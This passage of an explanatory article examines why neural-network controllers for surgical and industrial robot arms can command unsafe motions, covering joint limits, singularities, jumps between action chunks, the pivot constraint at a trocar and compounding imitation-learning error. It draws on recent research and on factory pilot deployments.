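# Safety of learned controllers in surgical and industrial robot arms

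## What is a learned controller, and what stands between it and the motors?

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by motorised joints, with a tool at the far end. In most industrial and surgical arms, a person decides where the tool goes, either an engineer who programs the path in advance or a surgeon who steers from a console. A learned controller takes over some or all of that job. Its core is a policy, a function that maps what the robot senses to its next movement command. The policy is a neural network trained on examples or by trial and error, whereas older controllers follow rules written by engineers. Ordinary software turns the network's output into motor commands, and "learned controller" means the network and that software together.

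Several layers of mostly conventional control usually sit between the network and the motors, and the protection each one gives depends on what it measures.

### An arm with two joints

Take an arm that moves in a vertical plane. A shoulder joint sits on a bench, an upper link 0.5 metres long runs from it to an elbow, and a second link of the same length runs from the elbow to the end effector, the working tip (a gripper, a needle driver, a welding head). Two angles describe the posture: q1, the angle of the upper link above the horizontal, and q2, the angle by which the elbow turns the second link away from the line of the first. The position of the tip follows from trigonometry:

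x = 0.5 cos q1 + 0.5 cos(q1 + q2)

y = 0.5 sin q1 + 0.5 sin(q1 + q2)

Inverse kinematics is the reverse problem of finding the joint angles that put the tip at a desired position. For a tip 0.5 metres out and 0.5 metres up, there are two answers, (0°, 90°) with the elbow low and (90°, −90°) with the elbow high. Joint limits, the angles beyond which the mechanism cannot turn, may rule one of them out. Industrial arms commonly have six or seven joints, and with seven there are usually infinitely many postures for one tip position and orientation. Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators*, note that inverse kinematics for arms with many joints generally has no closed-form solution, so software often has to search for the angles numerically.

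Speeds need a further step. Differentiating the two equations gives the speed of the tip as a weighted sum of the joint speeds, and the table of weights is the Jacobian. With the arm at (0°, 90°) it reduces to

vx = −0.5 ω1 − 0.5 ω2

vy = 0.5 ω1

where ω1 and ω2 are the speeds of shoulder and elbow in radians per second. To raise the tip straight up at 0.1 metres per second, the shoulder must turn at 0.2 and the elbow at −0.2, about 11 degrees per second each. The weights change with posture, and when the arm is almost straight even a slow pull of the tip towards the shoulder demands enormous joint speeds (such a posture is a singularity). The same weights also convert forces. A 2-kilogram part in the gripper presses down with about 20 newtons, which at this posture the shoulder must resist with a torque of about 10 newton-metres. The elbow has to supply none, because the part hangs directly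 above it.

### From camera image to motor current

Suppose the arm has to lift that part. Cameras supply images, and encoders in the joints supply the current angles. Some robots also sense touch, such as the humanoid that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car maker, tried out in its car plant. It combines vision with tactile feedback and joint position, according to ITZine's *Гуманоидный робот Xiaomi закручивает 9 из 10 гаек на автомобильном заводе*.

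Several recent systems start with a planning network. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe Google's planning model as a "high-level brain" that works out the steps of a task and leaves motor execution to a second network. That second network is the policy in the sense used here. It uses the images, the joint angles and the current step to compute an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot executes before the policy takes in a new observation. For the lift, a chunk might hold 25 entries of "up 2 millimetres", one for every fiftieth of a second. The tip would then rise 5 centimetres based on a single observation.

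Inverse kinematics turns each 2-millimetre step into a change of about a quarter of a degree at each joint, and other software adds intermediate points to keep the motion smooth. About a thousand times a second, a joint-level controller compares the target angle with the measured one and computes the torque needed to close the gap. The shoulder needs 10 newton-metres to hold the part against gravity. With a 100-to-1 gearbox, the motor must supply a hundredth of that, ignoring friction and the weight of the arm. A motor that produces 0.1 newton-metres per ampere therefore needs about 1 ampere. The drive, which is the power electronics beside the motor, holds the current at that level by switching the motor's voltage thousands of times a second.

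Drives also limit current, torque and speed to protect the hardware, but these limits can change the arm's path. If the drive capped the elbow at half the speed needed for the lift while the shoulder kept its required speed, the tip would drift back towards the base at 0.05 metres per second as it rose, about 27 degrees off course. Many controllers therefore slow all the joints in proportion when one reaches its limit.

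Beside all this, certified safety hardware can trigger a protective stop, which halts the arm whatever the policy commands.

| Layer | Output | Typical rate | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Images | 30–60 per second | No |
| Task planner | Next step of the task | Once every few seconds, or less often | Yes, where present |
| Policy | Action chunk | 1–10 chunks per second, 10–50 movements per second | Yes |
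| Inverse kinematics and smoothing | Joint targets | 100–1,000 per second | Seldom |
| Joint-level control | Torques | About 1,000 per second | Seldom |
| Motor drive | Currents | 10,000 per second or more | No |
| Safety hardware | Permission to move, or a stop | Every few milliseconds | No |

These rates are order-of-magnitude figures and vary between machines. The boundary between learned and conventional layers also varies. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues report that researchers have trained networks to solve inverse kinematics for arms with spare joints. Xiaomi's low-level controller, which responds in under a millisecond, combines conventional optimisation with reinforcement learning. Guards can also be learned. In DeepMind's newest system, a language model supervises the robot's decisions, which themselves come from a learned layer.

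Where the policy runs affects how quickly its commands reach the robot. Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind's latest robot model, runs on cloud servers, which adds delay to every command, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, citing Ars Technica. Google DeepMind (2026) also offers a smaller model that runs on the robot itself. With either model, the fast layers keep tracking the last targets they received without waiting for new ones, however old the image behind those targets.

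Nearly all the layers between the policy and the motors work in angles, speeds, torques and currents. They do not represent an artery or a colleague's hand unless an engineer has added a sensor and a rule for it. A smooth, slow command that stays within every joint limit will reach the motors even if it pushes a needle into the wrong tissue.

### Where the policy comes from

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce expert demonstrations. An expert steers the robot through the task many times while a computer records pairs of observations and actions. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters to bring its output for each observation as close as possible to the expert's action. The simplest version minimises the average squared difference between the two. The method needs no model of the task and no definition of success. Unless someone changes the error formula, it adds no separate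 penalty for dangerous actions, so a centimetre of error towards an artery counts the same as a centimetre away from it.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The designer writes a reward, say one point for a seated screw and a small deduction for each second, and the training program changes the policy to raise the expected total reward. Because early attempts are close to random and a real arm can break things, developers run most of the trials in simulation. Xiaomi's developers trained their low-level controller on millions of simulated scenarios with disturbances. What the policy learns to avoid depends on what the reward includes and how closely the simulator matches the real arm.

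A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers can train it by either method. It combines image recognition, language processing and control (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*). Xiaomi's VLA has 4.7 billion parameters. Developers commonly start from a model already trained on large amounts of images and text, then continue its training on robot demonstrations. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), DeepMind combined real demonstrations with thousands of simulated trials that another Google model generated from camera recordings of real scenes. One VLA can control several types of robot, and Google DeepMind says adapting its on-device model to a new one takes "a few hours of data".

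### Checking the path beforehand

A planner computes the whole path for a conventional programmed arm before the motors turn. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues describe the standard formulation, in which the arm's posture is a single point whose coordinates are the joint angles, obstacles are forbidden regions in that space, and the planner looks for a sequence of points from start to goal that stays outside them. An engineer can replay the sequence in simulation, measure the clearance at each point, compare the joint speeds with the limits and watch a slow run on the real machine. The forbidden regions have no simple formula, so in practice software tests postures along the path one at a time. Many planners also weigh a constraint against other objectives rather than strictly enforcing it, which is a good reason to check the finished path. The results of these checks hold as long as the work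 cell stays as the engineer modelled it.

With a policy, there is no such object to inspect, because each chunk depends on the latest image, which depends on what the previous chunk did. Checking a policy in advance would mean checking its output for every image the camera might deliver, and even a small colour image, 224 pixels square, consists of about 150,000 numbers. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues, who study networks that plan paths, list safety guarantees among the field's open problems. They add that a small change in the workspace can produce a large change in the space of joint angles that is absent from the training data. There is little reason to expect these problems to be easier for policies that work directly from images.

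Companies accept this because programming is expensive. Conventional robots usually do one repetitive task and need extensive engineering before they can do another, according to Skild AI, an American start-up that sells a general-purpose robot model (The Indian Express, *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*).

In soft-tissue surgery, the robot's path comes from the surgeon's hand rather than from a pre-checked program. *Medical robotics* (Yang, 2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots and placed robots that follow the user's commands at level 0, including those that scale down the surgeon's movements. A learned controller in surgery therefore replaces a person's continuous judgement.

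### The operating room and the factory floor

Tissue stretches and shifts when an instrument touches it, so a map of the anatomy goes out of date during the operation. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, names bleeding, variation between patients and complications as other differences between living surgery and laboratory work. The movements are small and the forces low, but an error of a few millimetres can cause irreversible injury. Stopping the robot is not always safe, because a halted instrument may still be holding a vessel or have a needle halfway through a stitch. But a surgeon watches throughout and can take over if an error develops slowly enough to notice.

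In a factory, the parts are mostly rigid and of known size, and stopping the robot usually only delays production. The danger comes from mass and speed. A 10-kilogram mass moving at 2 metres per second carries 20 joules, 64 times its energy at 0.25 metres per second. Because the robot repeats its task so often, even rare faults recur. Xiaomi's robot had a cycle of 76 seconds, according to InfoCity's *Xiaomi elektromobil zavodunda humanoid robotları işə saldı* (2026). At about 380 cycles in an eight-hour shift, a fault that occurs once in a thousand cycles would happen roughly twice in a five-day week. People may also be within the robot's reach. Apptronik's chief executive says the American company built its humanoid robot to work alongside people.

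### Deployment at the end of 2026

Learned controllers have reached live production lines, so far mostly as trials. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the system of that name as DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid used it at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and laid them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. DeepMind calls the work a pilot and reports 96% success, but that rate does not show whether a failure was a dropped bracket or a collision. UA.News reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult.

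In Xiaomi's shorter trial, its humanoid worked for three hours without human control, taking self-tapping nuts from a feeder and setting them on fixtures in time with the conveyor. It succeeded with 90.2% of them. At 76 seconds a cycle, three hours is about 142 cycles, or about 14 failures if each cycle counts as one attempt.

Both trials used humanoids, and there is less evidence for ordinary bolted-down arms. Skild AI has announced that its model "will power" robots on the Houston lines where Foxconn builds server racks for Nvidia, and that it will put its software into arms from ABB and Universal Robots. The companies call Houston an early commercial deployment, but an announcement is not evidence of how well the robots perform.

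In hospitals, surgeons still control the operation. *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), a discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes these machines as devices that a surgeon uses to control and move the instruments. Nordqvist writes that on the da Vinci, Intuitive Surgical's market-leading system, the surgeon steers the camera and instruments from a console and remains responsible for the procedure. New competitors have not obviously changed this. Singh (2026), in *J&J enters US robotic surgery market after device gets marketing authorization*, reports that the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's Ottava in July for operations in the upper abdomen, and that the company's marketing stresses the floor space the system saves.

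Autonomous soft-tissue surgery remains in the laboratory. The best-known system, SRT-H from Johns Hopkins University, has operated on gallbladders ex vivo (outside a living body). Nordqvist cites a May 2026 review that found the more advanced demonstrations had used only such tissue and animals. The FDA is still collecting views. Its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) invites manufacturers, clinicians and patients to a workshop on 2 and 3 December about the benefits and risks of robots that act autonomously or under remote control.

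## Why can a neural network command a motion the arm cannot safely make?

A policy outputs a list of numbers, and the last layer of an ordinary network can produce any numbers. Training makes them likely to resemble the demonstrated movements, but it does not build in the length of the arm's links or the top speed of its motors.

Sometimes the demonstrations used to train a network exceed what the robot can do. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a surgical policy on recordings of a surgeon's hand-held instruments. The fastest 1% of those movements exceeded 110 millimetres per second, but the robot's controller limited it to 50. The researchers therefore ran the learned movements at 5 steps per second, half the rate of the training data.

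The risk depends largely on what the policy outputs. Some policies output tip movements and leave conventional software to find the joint angles. Others output joint angles directly, so the network has learned some inverse kinematics, even if no one meant to teach it. Most of the measurements below come from networks trained only for inverse kinematics, because simple trigonometry gives the exact error of each answer. The same geometry applies to a full policy, though its error rates may differ.

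### Out of reach, past the stops, into itself

If a planar arm like the earlier one has two 300 mm links, its tip lies 600 cos(θ/2) mm from the shoulder when the elbow is bent by an angle θ. Reaching a target 650 mm away would require a cosine of 1.08, but no angle has a cosine above 1. A conventional solver based on this formula fails visibly, and an engineer can make the robot stop when that happens, whereas a network still returns two joint angles.

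von Oehsen, Fabisch and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Distal Teacher Learning with Numerical and Analytical Methods*, measured how bad such answers are. They gave a network for a six-joint arm, 1.12 m long, targets that lay 1.95 m from the base on average. A perfect answer would still have missed by about 0.83 m. The network missed by 1.62 m, with the tip's orientation off by some 112 degrees. When they replaced 1,000 of the 32,000 training samples with out-of-reach targets, the miss shrank to 1.17 m.

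Even when a target is within reach, the network can command a joint past its limit. The same network was trained only on the error at the tip, so turning an elbow past its stop did not increase its training error. von Oehsen and colleagues then added a penalty proportional to how far each joint exceeded its range. The results below are for training without the penalty and with the strongest penalty they tried on each arm.

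| Arm | Outputs past a joint limit, without penalty | With penalty | Mean position error, without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 joints | 13% | 1.0% | 9 mm | 14 mm |
| 6 joints | 71% | 1.2% | 8 mm | 40 mm |
| 15 joints | 100% | 1.6% | 7 mm | 13 mm |

An arm with more joints has more chances to exceed at least one joint limit. The penalty removed most violations but made the tip error almost five times as large on the six-joint arm, and about one output in a hundred still included an angle the joint could not reach. Clamping such an angle to the limit protects the mechanism but moves the tip. On the 300 mm arm, reducing the elbow angle by 10 degrees moves the tip by 52 mm.

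Self-collision is harder to rule out because it depends on several joints at once. If the planar arm had a third 300 mm link and both inner joints bent by 120 degrees, the links would form a triangle and the tip would strike the shoulder, even though each angle may be well within its limit. Tenhumberg, Mielke and Bäuml (2023), in *Efficient Learning of Fast Inverse Kinematics with Collision Avoidance*, cover every link with spheres and add up how deeply spheres on different links overlap. The sum is zero when the arm is clear of itself, so a training program can use it as a penalty. Ames, Morgan and Konidaris (2022), in *IKFlow*, however, drew their training postures at random from within the joint limits and left self-collisions for later work, so their network learned from some postures that a real arm could not take up.

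### Averaging two good answers

A point 424 mm from the shoulder of the two-link arm has two solutions, with the elbow at +90 or −90 degrees. Suppose the point lies straight ahead and half of the training examples use each solution. The matching shoulder angles are −45 and +45 degrees. For a network trained on squared error, the average error of an elbow output of q degrees is

½(q − 90)² + ½(q + 90)² = q² + 8,100

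which is smallest at q = 0. The same calculation puts the shoulder at 0. The arm points straight at the target with its links in line, and the tip ends up 600 mm out, an overshoot of 176 mm. A lopsided data set helps surprisingly little. If 70% of the examples have the elbow at +90 degrees, the best output is 36 degrees and the tip still overshoots by 146 mm.

In this toy case the training error stays so large that a developer would notice. In a real data set, ambiguous targets may be only a small share, so the average error can be acceptably low even though the output for those targets is useless.

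von Oehsen and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring where the tip landed instead of comparing joint angles, so that either elbow position counted as correct. Another remedy is to choose one preferred answer for every target, for example the posture closest to a default. Tenhumberg and colleagues found a catch in this. As the target moves across the workspace, the preferred posture switches abruptly from one family of solutions to another, and a network tends to blur the switch. They gave theirs two sets of outputs, so that each could stay with one family near the boundary.

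### Small tip movements, enormous joint speeds

The averaged posture is bad for a second reason, since a straight arm is at a singularity. Differentiating the formula for the tip's distance gives the elbow speed, in radians per second, that moves the tip directly towards or away from the shoulder at v mm per second:

elbow speed = v / (300 sin(θ/2))

At 50 mm per second with the elbow bent 60 degrees, the elbow must turn at 0.33 radians, or 19 degrees, per second. With the elbow bent 2 degrees, it must turn at 547 degrees per second, and the shoulder must turn in the opposite direction at half that speed. An arm whose joints can turn at up to 180 degrees per second, a common limit for collaborative robots, would reach that limit at a bend of about 6 degrees.

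The danger zone is thin, because when the elbow is bent 6 degrees the tip is already within a millimetre of full reach. But a policy can cross it by accident, and a wobble too small to see at the tip can then require a violent motion at the elbow. If the arm is fully stretched and the next command, a fiftieth of a second later, places the tip 1 mm closer to the base, the elbow must turn 6.6 degrees in that time, or 331 degrees per second.

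Engineers can lay out a work cell so that the arm never fully stretches, but arms with six or seven joints also have singularities well inside their workspace, where joint axes line up, often in the wrist. Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee (2026), in *Singularity Avoidance in Inverse Kinematics*, stress that these singularities are a property of the mechanism. Even a network that never computes a Jacobian has to approximate a mapping in which, near them, tiny movements of the tip require large movements of the joints.

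A common measure of closeness to a singularity is the condition number, which is the distance the arm's tip moves in its easiest direction divided by the distance it moves in its hardest direction, for the same amount of joint motion. For the two-link arm, it is about 4 at a bend of 60 degrees and about 143 at 2 degrees.

### Twelve solvers on one arm

Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee also ran the most direct comparison of learned and classical inverse kinematics so far. They tested 12 solvers on a model of the Franka Panda, a seven-joint research arm. Each solver received a target position and had to return joint angles that placed the end effector within 1 mm of it. They generated the 500 targets in the main test by picking joint angles and computing where the end effector would be, so every target was reachable.

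| Solver | Success alone | Success after classical refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Five classical iterative solvers | 100% | not needed |
| Plain network | 0% | 100% |
| IKFlow | 58.6% | 100% |
| CycleIK | 0% | 98.6% |
| GGIK | 0% | 100% |

The plain network missed by about 10 mm on average, and by 7 mm even on the easiest targets. It had only 20,000 training examples, compared with 2.5 million for IKFlow, which may partly explain the zero result. But more data alone is unlikely to close the gap. The network of von Oehsen and colleagues, trained on four million samples, placed their six-joint arm within 1 mm and about half a degree of the target only 10% of the time.

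IKFlow avoids the averaging problem by turning random numbers into many different joint solutions for the same target. Ames and colleagues reported an average error of 7.7 mm and 2.8 degrees on the Panda arm. The benchmark allowed IKFlow 100 candidates per target, which makes it far more likely that at least one comes within a millimetre.

IKFlow's success rate fell from 63% on targets like those in its training data to 33% on targets chosen to be near singularities. This drop is limited evidence of the speed problem because the benchmark tests only position, while the near-singular targets pushed the wrist towards alignment, which mainly restricts how the tip can rotate. No condition number in the main test exceeded about 58, and only 15 of the 500 targets had one above 20. Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee attribute the drop to the training data containing few such postures, which seems right.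 They call their results an optimistic bound, and the classical methods' perfect scores also come from these mild conditions.

In an older test, however, the network of von Oehsen and colleagues handled singular targets better than the classical solver TRAC-IK. On a six-joint arm, with orientation included and a looser tolerance of 10 mm, TRAC-IK's success rate fell from 98% on ordinary targets to 87% on singular ones, while the network's stayed at about 95%. A network can return a posture that is close enough without inverting a matrix. But success on isolated targets is weak evidence about joint speeds, which depend on how far apart the answers to neighbouring targets are. Neither study thoroughly tested that distance close to a singularity.

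### What the repairs give up

Damped least squares is the oldest of the usual repairs. An ordinary solver looks for joint speeds q̇ that produce the wanted tip speed ẋ exactly, given the Jacobian J. The damped version accepts some error at the tip in return for slower joints. It minimises

‖J q̇ − ẋ‖² + λ² ‖q̇‖²

where λ sets the price of joint speed. The solution is q̇ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹ẋ, with I the identity matrix.

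Suppose the two-link arm receives the same command, 50 mm per second outwards, with λ = 0.05, a value from the benchmark (lengths in metres). At a bend of 2 degrees, the elbow speed drops from 547 to about 5 degrees per second, and the tip moves at only 0.4 mm per second. At 60 degrees, where there was no danger, the tip still loses about 12% of its speed. Many controllers therefore raise λ only when the arm approaches a singularity. A solver that repeats the step many times for a fixed target can still end up very close to it, as the benchmark scores show, but a controller that takes one step per cycle towards a moving target falls behind.

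Constrained optimisation minimises only the tip error and treats the limits on joint angles, joint speeds and closeness to a singularity as strict bounds instead of penalties. With joint speeds capped at 180 degrees per second, the same arm at a bend of 2 degrees would move its tip at 16 mm per second along the intended line. Requiring the elbow to stay bent by at least 10 degrees would reduce the arm's reach by 2.3 mm. The speed bound holds exactly for the commanded speeds, but solvers usually enforce the singularity bound through a linear approximation that is accurate only for small steps. Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee put the computing time at 2 to 50 milliseconds, compared with less than one for the classical solvers. The longer time is slow relative to a joint controller that runs a thousand times a second. If the bounds conflict, there may be no solution, and an engineer has to decide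 beforehand what the robot does in that case.

A third approach uses the network for a first guess and a classical solver to refine it, as in the last column of the table above. Refinement corrected guesses from the plain network that were as much as 207 mm off, and it took 3.4 iterations on average, compared with 11.1 when the solver started from scratch. The CycleIK guesses that still failed had started only 5 to 40 mm from the target, no further than many that succeeded, so the size of the first error can't be used to predict which guesses will fail.

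*MorphIK* (Clasmeier, Habekost and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to arms that were not in the network's training data. On 44 real arm designs, the best of 16 guesses missed by 4% of the arm's reach on average. One damped step reduced the error to 0.4%, and three steps reduced it to 0.03%, or about a third of a millimetre for an arm with a one-metre reach. The worst cases improved much less. For six-joint arms, one target in a hundred still had an error of at least 0.77% of reach after three steps, or nearly 8 mm at a one-metre reach. These worst cases matter more than the average for a factory that repeats a movement hundreds of times a shift.

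A refined answer can be as accurate as the arm itself. Tenhumberg and colleagues reached 0.1 mm accuracy on a humanoid with 19 joints in under 10 milliseconds, including collision avoidance. Their solver has a separate stage that moves the arm out of collision while holding the tip in place. Plain damped least squares, however, corrects only the tip error and may move a safe guess into a joint limit or another link, so the final posture needs its own check.

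### Jumps between action chunks

Many recent policies avoid averaging in the same way as IKFlow. They use methods, usually called diffusion and flow matching, that transform random numbers into one of the plausible action chunks over several passes through the network. The next chunk starts from fresh random numbers, so one chunk may take the gripper over an obstacle and the next may take it underneath. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that both can be valid continuations of the same movement and the switch between them can still be a large jump. If the two paths are 40 mm apart at the switch, and the next command is due a fiftieth of a second later, the tip would have to move at 2 metres per second.

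Delay makes this worse. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites a large vision-language-action model that took 321 milliseconds to respond even after other researchers had optimised it for speed. At 50 commands per second, the robot would make 16 more movements from the old chunk of commands before the new one arrived, and the new chunk would be based on an image taken before those movements.

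In *SEAM*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the jumps in ten simulated tabletop tasks. Their policy, π0.5, predicted movements in chunks of 50 and executed 10 from each. They measured jerkiness as the difference between each change in the command and the change before it, which averaged 0.195 at chunk boundaries and 0.094 inside chunks. They then compared three repairs that need no retraining.

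| Method | Task success | Jerkiness at boundaries | Computing time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 94.8% | 0.195 | 1.00 |
| Averaging overlapping chunks | 82.7% | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| Real-time chunking | 95.1% | 0.090 | 1.22 |
| SEAM | 95.7% | 0.141 | 1.01 |

Averaging gives the smoothest motion but the worst results, because the mean of a path above the obstacle and a path below it runs into the obstacle. It also needs a new chunk at every step, so its total computing time is far higher than the figure in the last column. Real-time chunking, the method of Black and colleagues, fixes the movements the robot will make before the new chunk is ready. The policy then generates the rest of the chunk to fit them, staying close to the old plan at first and less so over the following steps. SEAM uses a simple formula to shift the new chunk towards the old one, which takes almost no time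 but removes less of the jump. With 1,300 trials per method, the differences in success between no repair, real-time chunking and SEAM are small enough to be due to chance.

Black and colleagues ran π0.5 on a pair of real six-joint arms and added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to imitate a larger model or a distant server. With averaging, the arms oscillated so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop, and those trials could not continue. Real-time chunking showed no loss of performance at either delay. Stopping between chunks also worked but became slower as the delay grew. All three experimenters are affiliated with Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5. They scored task progress, not contact forces, so the trials do not show how hard an arm might hit something during a jump.

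Developers can also build in continuity during training. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes a method that trains the policy to continue from movements the robot is already committed to, but this requires retraining the policy.

Conventional software that processes the policy's output can remove the spike too. The surgical platform in *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) fits a smooth curve from the current motion to each new target. The curve normally takes half a second, or longer if needed to stay within the limits on acceleration and jerk. The instrument then arrives late, and a smooth curve from one plan to another may cross tissue that both plans avoided.

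### The fixed point at the incision

In keyhole surgery, the instrument enters the body through a trocar, a short tube in the abdominal wall. The shaft must pivot at that point because moving sideways would injure the wall. A rigid instrument can move in six ways in free space but only four through a trocar: in and out, tilting in two directions, and turning about its own axis. The position of the tip therefore determines the tilt. A policy that outputs a full tip position and orientation can specify combinations that the instrument cannot reach, however many joints the arm has. *Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (2026) describes a two-arm test cell whose software returns any impossible rotation to the program that sent it.

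In that cell, a 5 mm shaft passes through a 6 mm port, which leaves only 0.5 mm of play on each side when the shaft is upright and none when it tilts about 34 degrees. One arm starts at a tilt of 18 degrees, which reduces the play to 0.37 mm. The controller keeps the deviation below 0.34 mm 95% of the time.

The pivot creates a similar speed problem. When the instrument has just entered the abdomen, a modest command from the policy can make the arm outside lurch. In Rodriguez and colleagues' controller, the shaft's rotation speed equals the sideways speed of the tip divided by the length of shaft inside the body. If the instrument is 350 mm long and its tip moves sideways at 10 mm per second, the outer end has to swing the other way at 25 mm per second with 100 mm of shaft inside, and at 165 mm per second with only 20 mm inside.

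On the da Vinci, a mechanical linkage holds the pivot in place, so even a nonsensical command cannot drag the shaft sideways through the abdominal wall. General-purpose arms rely on software to hold the pivot, and the software can be no more accurate than its stored position for the incision. Rodriguez and colleagues report deviations below a millimetre in a phantom, ex vivo and in live pigs. They computed these deviations from the robot's joint angles and the commanded pivot, so they measure how closely the arm kept to the stored point, which may differ from the actual incision once the abdominal wall moves. *RCM Constraint-Consistent Dynamic Control in Surgical Robots* (Li, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem with a controller that works directly on joint torques and allows the pivot to move over time.

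A learned policy can strain the pivot even when the motions it commands are geometrically possible. Yee and colleagues compared 31 policy designs in a simulator, ending a trial and counting it as a violation when the shaft strayed more than 10 mm from the trocar point. This happened when the policy pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into the floor of the model. Designs with a smaller error on recorded demonstrations tended to behave less safely in these trials, which is a reason not to choose a policy by its training score.

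The best design then completed the removal of the appendix in three of four live rabbits, with a surgeon telling it which phase of the operation came next. The robot's software allowed cutting current only if the policy had made two strong enough requests in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and the operator had given the release. A feasible movement with the wrong tissue between the jaws would pass all the automatic checks, so only the operator at the interlock could prevent the injury.

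## Why do small errors grow while the policy runs?

Small errors can grow because each command from a robot policy changes what the camera sees next, unlike a mistake in labelling a photograph, which doesn't affect the next photograph. Suppose a policy guides a needle towards an entry point and places it 1 mm too far left. The surgeon approached along nearly the same line in every demonstration, so the training data has few examples of the view from 1 mm to the left. The policy's next command is likely to be a little worse, and the needle may end up 2 mm off, where the training data has no examples at all.

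This growth is called compounding error. The policy's own commands move the arm into situations unlike those in its training data. A change of lighting, camera or objects can also create such situations. Each command can be small, smooth and within the joint limits, so the repairs described so far would not catch the problem.

### One factor decides the outcome

Let e(t) be the distance between the tip and the demonstrated path after t commands, and suppose each command adds a fresh error of 0.1 mm. The rest depends on a factor a, which describes what happens to the error that is already there:

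e(t+1) = a · e(t) + 0.1 mm

If the policy steers 5% of the way back towards the path at each step, a is 0.95. If it moves parallel to the path, a is 1. If the unfamiliar view causes it to steer further away by 5% of the deviation, a is 1.05.

| a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8 mm | 1.8 mm | 2 mm |
| 1 | 1 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm |
| 1.05 | 1.3 mm | 21 mm | 261 mm |

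At 50 commands per second, 100 steps take two seconds. After ten steps, the three cases are still within half a millimetre of each other, so a very short test would show little difference between them. With a = 0.95, the error never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2 mm.

A system is stable if the effect of a disturbance dies away. Open-loop stability means the effect dies away while the robot runs a fixed list of commands without feedback. Closed-loop stability means it dies away while a policy or a person observes the robot and adjusts its commands. An arm can be stable in one sense and unstable in the other.

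The formal definition compares two runs of the same system. After t steps, the gap between them must be at most C·ρᵗ times the starting gap, plus the sum over all steps k of C·ρᵗ⁻ᵏ times the difference between the two commands at step k. Because ρ is between 0 and 1, the effect of earlier differences shrinks over time. With C = 1, ρ = 0.95 and command errors of 0.1 mm, the limit on the gap is again 2 mm.

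### How copying an expert can destabilise a stable system

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a close copy of an expert may fail to keep a robot stable, even if the robot is stable by itself and the expert keeps it stable. In the paper's setting, the expert is smooth and deterministic, meaning it gives similar commands in similar states and always the same command in the same state. The learner is given recorded demonstrations but not the system's equations of motion, and it cannot experiment with the robot or query the expert further.

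They constructed a family of such problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the demonstrated states to roughly ε. Yet for any training method that returns a smooth policy, some member of the family makes the error in operation at least a constant times

min(1.05ᴴ · ε, 1/(ML²))

where H is the number of steps. L limits how sharply the policy's average command can change from one state to the next, and M limits how sharply that rate of change can itself vary. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 131. The second term is a ceiling at which the guaranteed growth stops. Because the proof restricts the policy and not the way it is trained, reinforcement learning from the same recordings does not help.

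The proof centers on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The numbers below use one choice of the free parameter in the construction. The state has two coordinates, p and q, and the controller can push them by u and v.

System A: next p = 1.2p + 0.3q + u, next q = −0.3p + 0.6q + v

System B: next p = −0.95p + 0.3q + u, next q = 0.6q + v

Without any pushes, both settle to zero. In the demonstrations, p is always zero, and the expert in either system applies u = −0.3q and v = 0. The two systems therefore produce the same recordings, even though their experts would react to a nonzero p in opposite ways.

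A smooth copy of the expert must react to p in some way, for example with u = kp − 0.3q. The next p is then (1.2 + k)p in system A and (k − 0.95)p in system B. The deviation shrinks in A only if k is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in B only if k is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of k works for both. The best compromise, k = −0.125, multiplies the size of the deviation by 1.075 at every step in either system, or by about 1,400 over 100 steps. Applying no control would be stable but would not copy the expert. In system A, the copied command −0.3q causes the instability because it cancels the coupling through which q pulls p back.

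Something must also first push p away from zero. In the full proof, this is the error the learner makes in another part of the state space, where the expert follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate from a finite number of demonstrations.

When the system is unstable without an expert controlling it, like an arm balancing a rod upright, the error in operation can grow as 2ᴴ, again up to a ceiling. This applies to every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, even if its policy is random or jumpy, or has a memory.

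### Why an earlier analysis was milder

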